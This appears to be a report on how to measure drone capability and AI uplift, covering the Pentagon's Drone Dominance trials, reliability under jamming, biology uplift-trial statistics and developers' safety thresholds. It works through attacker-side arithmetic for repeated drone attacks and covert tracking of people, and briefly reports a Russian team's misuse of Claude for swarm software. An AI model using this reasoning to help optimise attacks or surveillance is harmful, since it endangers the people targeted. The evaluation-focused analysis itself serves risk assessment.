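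Their judgement is compatible with the hit on the warehouse. Suppose a skilled pilot hits 70 per cent of the time with a working radio link and never without one, while an automated drone hits 50 per cent of the time either way. In a test without jamming, the pilot has a much higher hit rate. But if the enemy cuts the link on 40 per cent of flights along one part of the front, the pilot's rate there falls to 0.6 × 70 = 42 per cent, below the automated drone's. A test without jamming would rank the two in the wrong order for that part of the front, which is why the performance a drone retains under jamming matters so much here.

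### The Drone Dominance trials

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme is meant to test the whole chain at once, from the factory to a soldier hitting a target. The Pentagon plans to spend $1.1 billion on small attack drones over four rounds. Each round begins with a competition called a Gauntlet, and the companies that do best get the largest orders. Metz told the senators that the Pentagon was no longer buying drones based on written requirements.

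The first Gauntlet took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, over two weeks in February and March 2026. Metz counted 25 companies, though the published results list 26. Soldiers, marines and special forces flew the drones. They were experienced pilots, but most of the systems were new to them, and they had two hours of training on each. Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* reports that they flew about 800 sorties, including a 10-kilometre run to a net and missions that ended one room deep inside a building.

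Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* explains that each company got a score from 0 to 100. The score combined results on the long-distance and urban missions, the operators' opinions and an estimate of how many drones the company could produce. Skycutter, a small British company working with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, came first with 99.3. The American company Neros was second with 87.5, and the lowest score among the 11 companies that won orders was 70.

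DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports that Skycutter, which scored 99.3, came first on the long-distance mission, second on the urban mission and third in the operators' evaluation. The score therefore measures something like overall standing rather than a success rate, and readers can't calculate the share of successful sorties from it. According to the programme's website, the leaderboard was a snapshot of how the invited companies did on these missions and did not identify the best drones in the industry.

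Small differences in score mean little. The companies in eighth to eleventh place scored between 70 and 70.3. With about 32 sorties per company, one extra success would raise a plain success rate by about 3 percentage points, about ten times that 0.3-point gap. Zoldi reports that the weather, differences between pilots and the outdoor site all added noise.

The companies also modified their drones on the spot during the trial to help soldiers hit targets 10 kilometres away, which Metz praised. Some scores therefore mix results from several versions of a drone. Testing a single, unchanged version of each drone would avoid this.

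After each mission the operators answered a set of questions, including whether they would take the drone to battle. Their answers to that question correlated with every other measure. But they had just watched the drone succeed or fail, which would produce a correlation even if they had no insight into how it would do in a war. This weakens the case for using the question as a surrogate for hundreds of flights, although it would be much cheaper.

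### Was there jamming in the first round?

Press accounts differ on whether the drones faced jamming. Tech Times (2026) writes that Skycutter's drone flew in "deeply contested electromagnetic environments" where drones with radio links lost control. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* reports that the long-distance mission took place in a "non-jamming environment".

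The official record supports Defense Daily. Four days after the trial ended, Metz testified that the Georgia forest was a very difficult place for radio, and that the programme would test drones against the loss of communications and satellite navigation in the second round, in August. In a later webinar, which Zoldi summarises, he said that the pine canopy had been an unplanned stress on the radio links. Drones with radio links may well have lost contact in the first round, as Tech Times writes, but the cause seems to have been trees. Metz does not mention deliberate jamming in any of these statements.

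A good score in a forest is weak evidence of how a drone with a radio link would do against a jammer, because trees and weather don't adapt to the drone, while a person operating a jammer can.

### A cable at the top of the table

Skycutter's winning drone, the Shrike 10 Fiber, unwinds a thin fibre-optic cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video, so neither trees nor jammers can interrupt them. Metz told the senators that fibre-optic drones had performed well, and Zoldi lists them among the best systems at Fort Benning.

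The cable probably raised the score by keeping the drone under control on the long flight through the forest and by giving the pilot a clear picture until impact. Inside Unmanned Systems suggests that the picture strongly impressed evaluators who had little experience with such drones. If so, the cable would have improved the operators' opinions as well as the mission results. It does not explain the whole score, because Skycutter's rating for production also counted.

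None of this required AI, because a person could fly the drone all the way to its target. Software did help other competitors. Zoldi reports that many successful attack runs used some form of automated guidance at the end, and Metz mentioned programs that recognised the target over the last 100 metres. But the top score would be a very poor measure of progress in drone autonomy. In an uplift study, a cable that only some teams bought would distort the comparison, just as a better ready-made controller would in wind.

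To measure the cable's contribution, testers would have to fly the same drone with and without it. The second-round rules required this for fibre-optic drones at the qualifying event. Those rules are in the *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) from S2MARTS, the contracting channel the Pentagon used for the competition. Under the same rules, the government will publish a leaderboard but not its scoring method or calculations, so it won't be possible to tell from the ranking alone what difference the cable made.

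### The second round

The second Gauntlet took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in August 2026, after 49 companies presented 79 designs at a qualifying event in June.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Sorties | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Entrants | 25 companies | 23 designs from 19 companies |
| Pilots' training on each system | 2 hours | About 3 days, according to the rules |
| Long-distance mission | 10 km | 15 km |
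| Deliberate jamming | Apparently none | In separate lanes |

ExecutiveGov reports that the pilots repeated part of each run after dark, and that separate lanes exposed the drones to electronic warfare and to live attempts to bring them down. Separate lanes make the effect of jamming easier to see, because the same drone also flies without it. But they can't show whether darkness and jamming together are much worse than either alone, as speed and dense forest were in Helsinki.

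Drones in the Pentagon's latest Gauntlet probably did perform better than those in the first round, but the comparison that officials presented as a large improvement exaggerates the gain. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) quotes their statement that all 11 designs in the long-distance category reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of drones had reached 10 kilometres in the first round.

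It is unclear whether the 24 per cent is a share of individual drones, which would mean about three-quarters of the flights fell short, or of designs, which would make it exactly six out of 25. The second-round figure is clearly a count of designs, and a design could have "made it" by arriving once in many attempts.

The two groups of drones were also different. In the first round, the programme looked for drones that could do both missions, so the long-distance results included designs better suited to buildings. In the second, companies could enter for one mission only. The rules also excluded any long-distance drone that could not fly at least 10 kilometres at the June event. This removed the designs most likely to fall short, which a fair comparison would include.

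The second round averaged 81 sorties per design, which is enough for useful estimates of reliability. By the formula for the zero-failure test, 81 successes in a row would show a reliability of at least 96 per cent. The leaderboard gives only the order of finish, so readers can't tell whether the winner succeeded on 95 per cent of its sorties or 55 per cent.

The rules also allowed weaker evidence. A company could request time in a "demo lane" to show abilities that the standard tests did not cover, and the judges could consider its performance there. This is reasonable for a buyer who doesn't want to miss a good idea, but it lets success in a demonstration affect a score that otherwise depends on soldiers flying missions whose details the companies did not know beforehand.

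### Did the first round predict the second?

A useful score should at least predict the result of a similar trial six months later. Skycutter fell from first place to fourth in the long-distance category and missed the top five in close quarters. Neros came third in the long-distance category and first in close quarters. Perennial Autonomy won the long-distance category. It had taken over the first-round order of Napatree, the third-placed company.

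If Perennial counts as Napatree's successor, the four highest-ranked companies from the first round all won places in the second. Four lower-ranked first-round winners, Auterion, Ukrainian Defense Drones, Griffon and Ascent, competed again under their own names and did not win places. If the first-round ranking had no predictive value, such a complete split among eight companies would occur about once in 70 times. The top of the first leaderboard therefore seems to have reflected real differences between the companies.

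The cut-off for getting an order was much less informative. Swarm Defense Technologies, XTEND and Vector competed in the first round and won nothing in March, but by September they had taken three of the ten places in the second round. They may have improved their drones in the meantime, or the new missions may have suited them better.

### Rank and delivery

An end-to-end metric should include the number of drones a company delivers, because a drone that isn't delivered can't complete a sortie. The programme tried to account for this by estimating production capacity, and it listed Skycutter among the companies with strong capabilities. Skycutter's operations director told Axios that SkyFall made 123,000 drones a month.

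*Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) compared the first-round orders with the programme's public tracker on 25 August, more than five months after the results. Only three of the 11 companies had delivered everything. They had placed second, sixth and seventh in the first round, an average of fifth, while three companies drawn at random would average sixth. Neros was the first to complete its order and received a bonus order for 2,000 drones. Skycutter had not completed its order, and every drone it had delivered was listed as awaiting inspection.

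Roblin notes that faulty components or bureaucracy might explain the delay in inspection. He attributes the late deliveries mainly to a shortage of non-Chinese parts, which American law required for many components. SkyFall's output in Ukraine was therefore a weak predictor of how fast the partners could supply a version redesigned without Chinese parts. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the top companies, because higher-ranked companies received larger orders.

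Even the overall delivery rate depends on which order total is used. The tracker showed 13,440 drones delivered out of 22,320 ordered, or 60 per cent. But the Drone Dominance Program had earlier announced on its website that the first round led to orders for 30,000, which would make the rate 45 per cent.

### Where tests and field reports agree

Test scores and field records agree most clearly about the radio link. At Fort Benning, drones that could work without one were among the best. In Ukraine, according to Inside Unmanned Systems, fibre-optic drones have a reputation for being highly lethal because they can't be jammed, and the Bumblebee hit the warehouse after losing contact. A test that cuts or weakens the link therefore seems to measure something that matters at the front, although the field evidence is only a general reputation and one attack.

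Companies with experience at the front tended to do well in the trials, though not consistently. SkyFall and Neros had both supplied drones to Ukraine before they took the first two places. But Ukrainian Defense Drones, the American arm of a Ukrainian mass producer, came sixth and then missed the second leaderboard, and the Ukrainian company General Cherry won no order in the first round. Where field experience and trial results agree, the experience may have helped improve the results, since companies redesigned their drones after hearing from soldiers. This would make the trials realistic without showing that they can predict how an untried drone would perform in a war.

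Perennial comes closest to having both a trial result and a combat record, because it also supplies the Bumblebee. In *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026), the company claims that its drones proved their reliability "under heavily contested conditions". This is the maker's own description, and the Bumblebee's published flight count does not include the number of hits. A proper comparison would need success rates from both the trial and combat for the same version of the drone.

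Comparing trial scores with field success rates would also require more than a few drone designs. With 11 designs, the correlation would have to be at least 0.6 to reach the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and with four it would have to be at least 0.95. The first-round drones may not provide the missing data soon, because Metz expected the armed forces to use most of them in training.

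## Which metric fits which kind of harm

Someone who has a working drone can expect

*n* × *r* × *k*

successes, where *n* is the number of tries, *r* the drone's reliability and *k* the share of that reliability it keeps in real conditions. With 20 tries, a reliability of 40 per cent and half of it retained, that is 20 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4 successes. Doubling any factor doubles the result, but only if the other two stay the same, and often they don't.

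| | Tries | Reliability | Share retained | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 40% | 50% | 4 |
| Twice the tries, nothing else changes | 40 | 40% | 50% | 8 |
| Twice the tries, because the team skips testing | 40 | 25% | 50% | 5 |
| Twice the reliability, nothing else changes | 20 | 80% | 50% | 8 |
| Twice the reliability, because the team tunes the drone to one hall | 20 | 80% | 30% | 4.8 |

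A tester who measured only the number of tries, or only reliability in that hall, would report a doubling in all four cases, even though the actor gains 25 per cent or less in two of them.

The factors also differ in how much they can rise. A drone with 80 per cent reliability can improve by at most a quarter, and one that keeps 30 per cent of its reliability outdoors could more than triple that share, but the number of tries has no such limit.

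Building faster matters mainly because it leaves time for more tries. If an actor has *T* days, needs *t* days to build the drone and *c* days for each try, and owns *D* single-use drones, the number of tries is the smaller of *D* and (*T* − *t*)/*c*. For example, suppose each try takes one day and AI cuts the building time from 40 days to 20.

| Situation | Tries without AI | Tries with AI |
|---|---|---|
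| 30 days, plenty of drones | 0 | 10 |
| 60 days, plenty of drones | 20 | 40 |
| 365 days, plenty of drones | 325 | 345 |
| 60 days, ten drones | 10 | 10 |

Saving 20 days makes the project possible for the first actor but barely helps the third. A study that reports only that AI halved the building time doesn't distinguish between these actors.

Autonomy can also raise the number of attempts, because a drone that flies itself doesn't take up a pilot's time. Holder writes that operators can already command vast swarms in ordinary language. If so, his point that a single drone can do only limited harm is less reassuring, because one person could use many drones at once.

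### The case for reliability and robustness

An actor with a fixed supply of working drones can improve only *r* and *k*. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* makes this case for armies. Their plans depend on large numbers of drones that complete missions without human control, and today's drones can't do so consistently. GovAI argues that a technically feasible drone isn't necessarily useful in combat.

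GovAI also describes a trade-off between reliability and robustness. The most capable AI models will probably need computers outside the drone, and an enemy can jam the link to them. Smaller models can run on board but do less. Suppose a drone with a large remote model has a reliability of 80 per cent and keeps 40 per cent of it under jamming, while one with a small onboard model has a reliability of 50 per cent and keeps 90 per cent. Under jamming, the first succeeds on 32 per cent of sorties and the second on 45 per cent, so anyone choosing by reliability alone would pick the drone that does worse under jamming. The trade-off applies only to models that make decisions in flight, since a model that writes the software beforehand needs no link.

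Reliability may also affect how closely people watch their drones. Anthropic expects pressure to treat human oversight as a cost instead of a safeguard once models reliably match a baseline like Andon Labs'. One supervisor could then run more drones, so there would be more tries and fewer people to stop a drone that had picked the wrong target.

### One success may be enough

Some attackers need only one success and can keep trying until they get it. For them, the right metric is the chance of at least one success, not the expected number of successes. If each try has a 5 per cent chance of success, ten independent tries give a 40 per cent chance of at least one, and 50 tries give 92 per cent. If each try has a 20 per cent chance, the figures are 89 per cent and almost 100 per cent. A drone that fails 19 times out of 20 could therefore be good enough for such an attacker, though it would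 be useless to a delivery company.

The calculation flatters the attacker, though, because it assumes independent tries, no consequences for failing and an endless supply of drones.

Failures often share a cause. Suppose a drone's software can cope with one building in ten, and the drone succeeds on half its tries at those buildings and never at the others. Its average success rate is 5 per cent. Ten tries at a randomly chosen building have only about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, because at nine buildings in ten every try fails for the same reason. The expected number of successes in ten tries is 0.5 whether or not failures share a cause, so that figure doesn't reveal the problem.

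A failed try can also end the series, because somebody notices the drone or the police find the wreck. If each try has a success rate of *p* and each failure a probability *q* of ending the series, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

*p* × (1 − *a*ⁿ) / (1 − *a*), where *a* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Parts also run out. Matt Smith, the reporter who built a drone with help from chatbots, waited a month for a kit that never arrived.

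| | 5% per try | 20% per try | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent tries | 40% | 89% | 2.2 |
| Ten tries, failures share a cause | 10% | 40% | 4.0 |
| Ten tries, each failure has a 20% chance of ending the series | 19% | 55% | 2.8 |
| Three independent tries | 14% | 49% | 3.4 |

All three complications lower the attacker's chances and make the success rate per try more important than it was with ten independent tries. The argument from repetition still holds for someone who has many cheap drones, can fail unnoticed and can find out why each try failed. Knowing the cause lets them avoid repeating the same failure. For this actor, the time from a failure to a working repair may be a better metric than reliability, and an AI model that reads flight logs could shorten it.

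### Harm from drones that fail

A drone that misses its target still comes down somewhere. Let *s* be the success rate in real conditions, *H* the harm from a success and *h* the average harm from a failure. The expected harm per try is then

*s* × *H* + (1 − *s*) × *h*.

If a failure does on average a tenth as much harm as a success, a 20 per cent success rate gives 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 units of harm per try, and a 10 per cent rate gives 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. Halving the success rate therefore lowers the harm by only about a third, and a larger share of the remaining harm falls on unintended victims.

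When the builders mean no harm, all of the harm comes from failures. Imagine 100 hobbyists who each fly a self-built autonomous drone 20 times a year. If 30 per cent of flights fail and one failure in a hundred injures somebody, they cause six injuries a year. Now suppose AI makes building easier, so that the number of hobbyists rises to 400, and also halves the failure rate. Injuries rise to 12 a year, although each drone is safer. An uplift study that compared builds would report an improvement in safety. Predicting the number of injuries also requires an estimate of how many more people will build drones.

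The number of injuries also depends on how drones fail, which is another reason to record safe aborts separately from crashes. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, Anthropic's new usage policy requires that operators of potentially dangerous autonomous equipment can monitor and stop it, and that it stays safe if Claude disconnects. Evaluators could test the disconnection requirement on drones by cutting the connection at random moments and counting the safe landings.

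### Lone actors, armed groups and states

The effect of the same improvement depends on the actor. Suppose AI raises the success rate per try from 5 to 10 per cent. A lone actor with three drones then has a 27 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, up from 14 per cent. An armed group with 100 drones can expect ten successes instead of five. A state whose engineers already achieve 40 per cent gains nothing from software that achieves 10.

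| Actor | Tries it can afford | Skill without AI | Most informative metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | A few | Usually low | Share of people who get a working build in the time they would spend on it |
| Armed group | Dozens or hundreds | Some technical members | Expected successes, and repair time after a failure |
| State | Thousands | Professional engineers | Robustness against an opponent, compared with its existing drones |

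An uplift study with amateurs is evidence about lone actors and perhaps small groups. To learn what a model adds to a state's weapons programme, researchers would have to recruit aerospace engineers, who would perform much better than amateurs without AI.

Real actors don't always fit these types. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* describes a small team of Russian freelancers who took civilian and military contracts and used Claude to write software for an attack-drone swarm. Eight of the nine accounts linked to them were used only for work unrelated to weapons. The team claimed to have money from a Russian state research fund and the defence ministry, which Anthropic could not verify. If the claim is true, a team with the skills of a small company was supplying a customer that had the resources of a state, and the number of tries would depend on that customer.

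The case also shows how little an outsider can measure. The group tested its software in simulation and on real circuit boards, but Tom's Hardware notes that it is unclear whether anything flew. The record shows that Claude saved the developers work, but it contains no success rate.

Holder worries most about AI models that control drones themselves. The relevant figures for that risk would be the model's own success rate and how often it does something its operators didn't ask for. Uplift can't measure that risk because it is a difference between two groups of people.

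### What counts as success in covert tracking

The usual metrics are a poor fit for the harm of secretly following someone. Drone-Bench's Follow task, for example, doesn't measure whether the person notices the drone, so a loud drone hovering close behind their head could get a full score.

Suppose drone A keeps all ten volunteers in view for ten minutes, but all ten notice it within the first minute. Drone B keeps only six of ten in view for the full time, and one of those six notices it. The success rate for following is 100 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B. The success rate for following unnoticed is zero for A and 50 per cent for B.

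The rate that matters depends on the harm. If the aim is to learn where someone lives, one complete flight may be enough, so the right measure is the chance of at least one success in a series of attempts, which probably ends once the drone is noticed. If the aim is to frighten someone, being noticed is how the drone does harm. A drone that picks out the wrong person violates that person's privacy, and recording this only as a failure leaves out that harm.

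Researchers could measure how long a drone follows a volunteer before the volunteer notices it or the drone loses them, and plot the results as a survival curve. But volunteers who have consented to being followed will look out for a drone and probably notice it sooner than a stranger would, so the study would understate the risk.

### A trial whose endpoints disagreed

After choosing the harm and actor to study, researchers have to commit to one primary endpoint. That choice matters a lot, as a biology trial shows. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

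| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI makes no difference. The primary endpoint showed no benefit from the models, but only nine people in the whole trial completed all three tasks, four of them in the AI arm. The 95 per cent interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

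Other outcomes favoured AI. The AI arm's average time to succeed at cell culture, counted up to the end of the study, was about six days shorter. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps the AI arm had the higher completion rate. Anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead reappears in the later steps and the 21 results are not separate pieces of evidence.

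After seeing the results, the researchers also fitted one statistical model to all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. For the core tasks, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio for completing all three was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model uses data from all the tasks and participants in the trial. This is reasonable if AI helps with all the tasks in a similar way. The participants' chat logs give some reason to doubt this, since the AI models gave usable instructions for cell culture but often produced wrong sequences for cloning.

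A modest benefit is the most plausible reading, but the trial did not establish one. It did show that the absolute success rate of such novices with mid-2025 models was probably no higher than 13 per cent (by the Wilson interval) under the trial's conditions. Those conditions were easier than reality in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to link the tasks into one continuous project.

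### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, with or without help. The biology researchers had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The actual rates were far lower than either set of figures, so the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

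Studies need many more teams when success rates are close to zero. With the usual 80 per cent power, detecting a rise from 30 to 60 per cent takes 42 teams per arm, while detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, also a doubling, takes about 434.

The opposite problem is a ceiling effect, when nearly everyone succeeds without AI, leaving little room for it to improve results. A ceiling can also appear partway through a study as models improve. The biology trial gave participants two new models in its last weeks.

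Expert opinion is an unreliable way to avoid either problem. Cloning and virus production turned out to be harder than the researchers expected, but cell culture, which they had thought would depend on skills learned from a mentor, was easier. A better method is a pilot study with a dozen people like those in the control arm. If between 20 and 60 per cent of them succeed, there is room to detect a change in either direction. Testing at several levels of difficulty, like the wind speeds in a severity curve, makes it more likely that at least one level falls in that range.

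Researchers can also add easier milestones. The biology trial had one for each task, such as keeping cells alive through one round of growth instead of three. But the milestones came late in each task, so researchers learned little from them about people who got stuck early. For a drone, useful early milestones might be reading the camera, holding a position and flying to a chosen point.

### Combining several outcomes

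A composite score combines several outcomes into one number. Suppose a study scores each arm out of 100 on speed, on reliability and on robustness, then averages the three scores.

| | Speed | Reliability | Robustness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Control arm | 50 | 65 | 65 | 60 |

The averages are equal, so the study reports no uplift. But that result depends on the weights. If speed counted double, the AI arm would score higher, 67.5 to 57.5. Without speed, it would score lower, 45 to 65. Averaging also lets a team's speed offset its drone's failure outdoors. Multiplying reliability by robustness avoids this, since a drone that loses all its reliability outdoors gets a zero.

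The biology trial's primary endpoint was also a composite that required participants to pass all three tasks. This kind of endpoint measures the whole chain but tends to produce floor effects. Counting anyone who passes at least one task would produce more successes, but mostly on the easiest task.

Ranked endpoints let researchers order outcomes by importance without choosing weights. In this hypothetical study, a build can reach level 1 (a working prototype), level 2 (passing a reliability test) or level 3 (passing the same test in wind). Hours of work are used only to break ties between builds at the same level.

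| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm | Level 3, 30 hours | Level 2, 12 hours | Level 1, 6 hours | Level 1, 8 hours |
| Control arm | Level 3, 38 hours | Level 2, 25 hours | Level 1, 20 hours | Nothing works |

Researchers compare each of the four AI teams with each of the four control teams, which gives 16 pairs. The AI team wins 11 and loses 5, so the win ratio is 11/5, or 2.2. Four of those wins come only from the tie-breaker, speed. Without it, the AI teams have 7 wins and 5 losses, a ratio of 1.4. Speed therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent advantage, so a study should report how many pairs each outcome decided. With so few teams, chance could easily produce either ratio.

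A ranked endpoint suits drones because it credits partial progress without letting speed outweigh reliability. The ranking has to be in the registered plan, because anyone who has seen the results can find an order that favours one arm.

The plan also has to specify whose results count. In the biology trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not finishing. Leaving them out lowered the P-value for the cell-culture result from 0.059 to 0.025, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had registered the primary endpoint before the tasks began and the analysis plan before they knew who was in which arm, so readers can see that the significant result was secondary. Without those documents, a paper could have reported the same data as proof that AI helps.

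For a study of amateurs, a sensible primary endpoint would be the share of teams that, within a fixed number of hours, build a drone that then completes a set number of sorties in stated conditions without further changes. This endpoint covers time (the hour limit), reliability (the number of sorties) and robustness (the conditions). If a pilot study finds that hardly any teams meet this standard, the ranked version can replace it.

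### How to validate a surrogate

Even this endpoint is a surrogate for harm. To validate a surrogate, researchers have to show that when an intervention changes it, the real outcome changes accordingly, not only that the two are correlated.

Suppose that among teams working without AI, those that finish a prototype in 10 hours build drones that succeed in the field 80 per cent of the time, and those that take 20 hours build drones that succeed 50 per cent of the time. Build time predicts success well because skilled teams work faster and build better drones. Now suppose the slower teams get an AI model and also finish in 10 hours. The correlation would predict a success rate of 80 per cent, but their drones may still succeed only 50 per cent of the time, because the model has made the teams faster without making them more skilled.

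In the late 1980s, a large medical trial found that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths, even though irregular heartbeats were a known sign of danger.

Stronger validation of a surrogate therefore uses many trials. For each trial, researchers calculate the intervention's effect on both the surrogate and the real outcome. If the effect on the surrogate closely predicts the effect on the real outcome, a later trial can measure only the surrogate. This holds only for similar interventions, so a surrogate that works for better controllers may not work for AI coding help.

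No drone metric appears to have passed this test. None of the experiments measured harm, the real outcome, and the published field records don't supply that data either.

Researchers can still test separately whether scores in simulation predict real flights, whether reliability in calm air predicts reliability in wind, and whether AI's effect on one measure predicts its effect on the next. Early results are not encouraging. Fable 5 passed the simulated navigation task but couldn't get between real rooms. In biology, leading models outperform experts on written tests, yet access to them didn't significantly raise the number of novices who completed the laboratory work. Participants who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture either, so usage is also a poor surrogate.

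### Do AI developers have a threshold for drones?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish frameworks that describe which AI capabilities would require stronger safeguards. None of these frameworks has a separate threshold for drones or other conventional weapons.

| Framework | Areas with thresholds | How it expresses a misuse or research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Meaningful help to novices compared with the tools of 2021 |
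| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Significant help to people with basic training, or replacing whole research teams |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Additional expected harm compared with a world without generative AI |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out five criteria for adding a capability area. The capability must have a plausible path to harm, and that harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be new, meaning the same actor could not have caused it at that scale or cost with older tools. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, there must be evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".

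Drone autonomy would not easily meet several of these criteria. Few lone actors could kill thousands of people with drones, and Holder thinks a motivated person could have built the software in 2022. A large swarm controlled by a small group might meet both criteria, since the framework allows for harm that is new for a particular actor. But the framework also requires closely matched evaluations, and drone metrics lack that validation.

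OpenAI may change these criteria. In May 2026, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August, the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to mentioning the subject. Its threshold for automated research lists robotics and weapons development among the fields where fast progress could threaten international security, but for now Anthropic evaluates only research on AI itself. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI doubled the pace of AI progress. A model could therefore help thousands of amateurs build reliable drones without coming close to either condition.

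Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the measure closest to harm potential. Its thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". A similar threshold for drones would require estimates of how much AI changes *n*, *r* and *k*, how much harm each success and each failure causes, and how many actors would try. An uplift study can estimate *r* and *k*. The number of actors has to come from intelligence services or police records, and may be the most uncertain of these estimates.

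The rest of the industry seems to have similar priorities. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour by AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which covers twelve companies, gives biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research as its examples of thresholds.

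Developers also restrict drone work by banning particular uses. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced rules that take effect on 12 November and draw on cases of misuse from the past year. Business Today reports that they cover guidance and control software for weapons, arming drones, and tracking people without their consent. Such a ban needs no outcome metric because it applies whether or not the drone works. Anthropic banned the Russian freelancers' accounts without knowing whether their swarm could fly. A company still needs measurements to decide how much to spend on enforcement and whether a new model is safe to release if some people will get around the ban.
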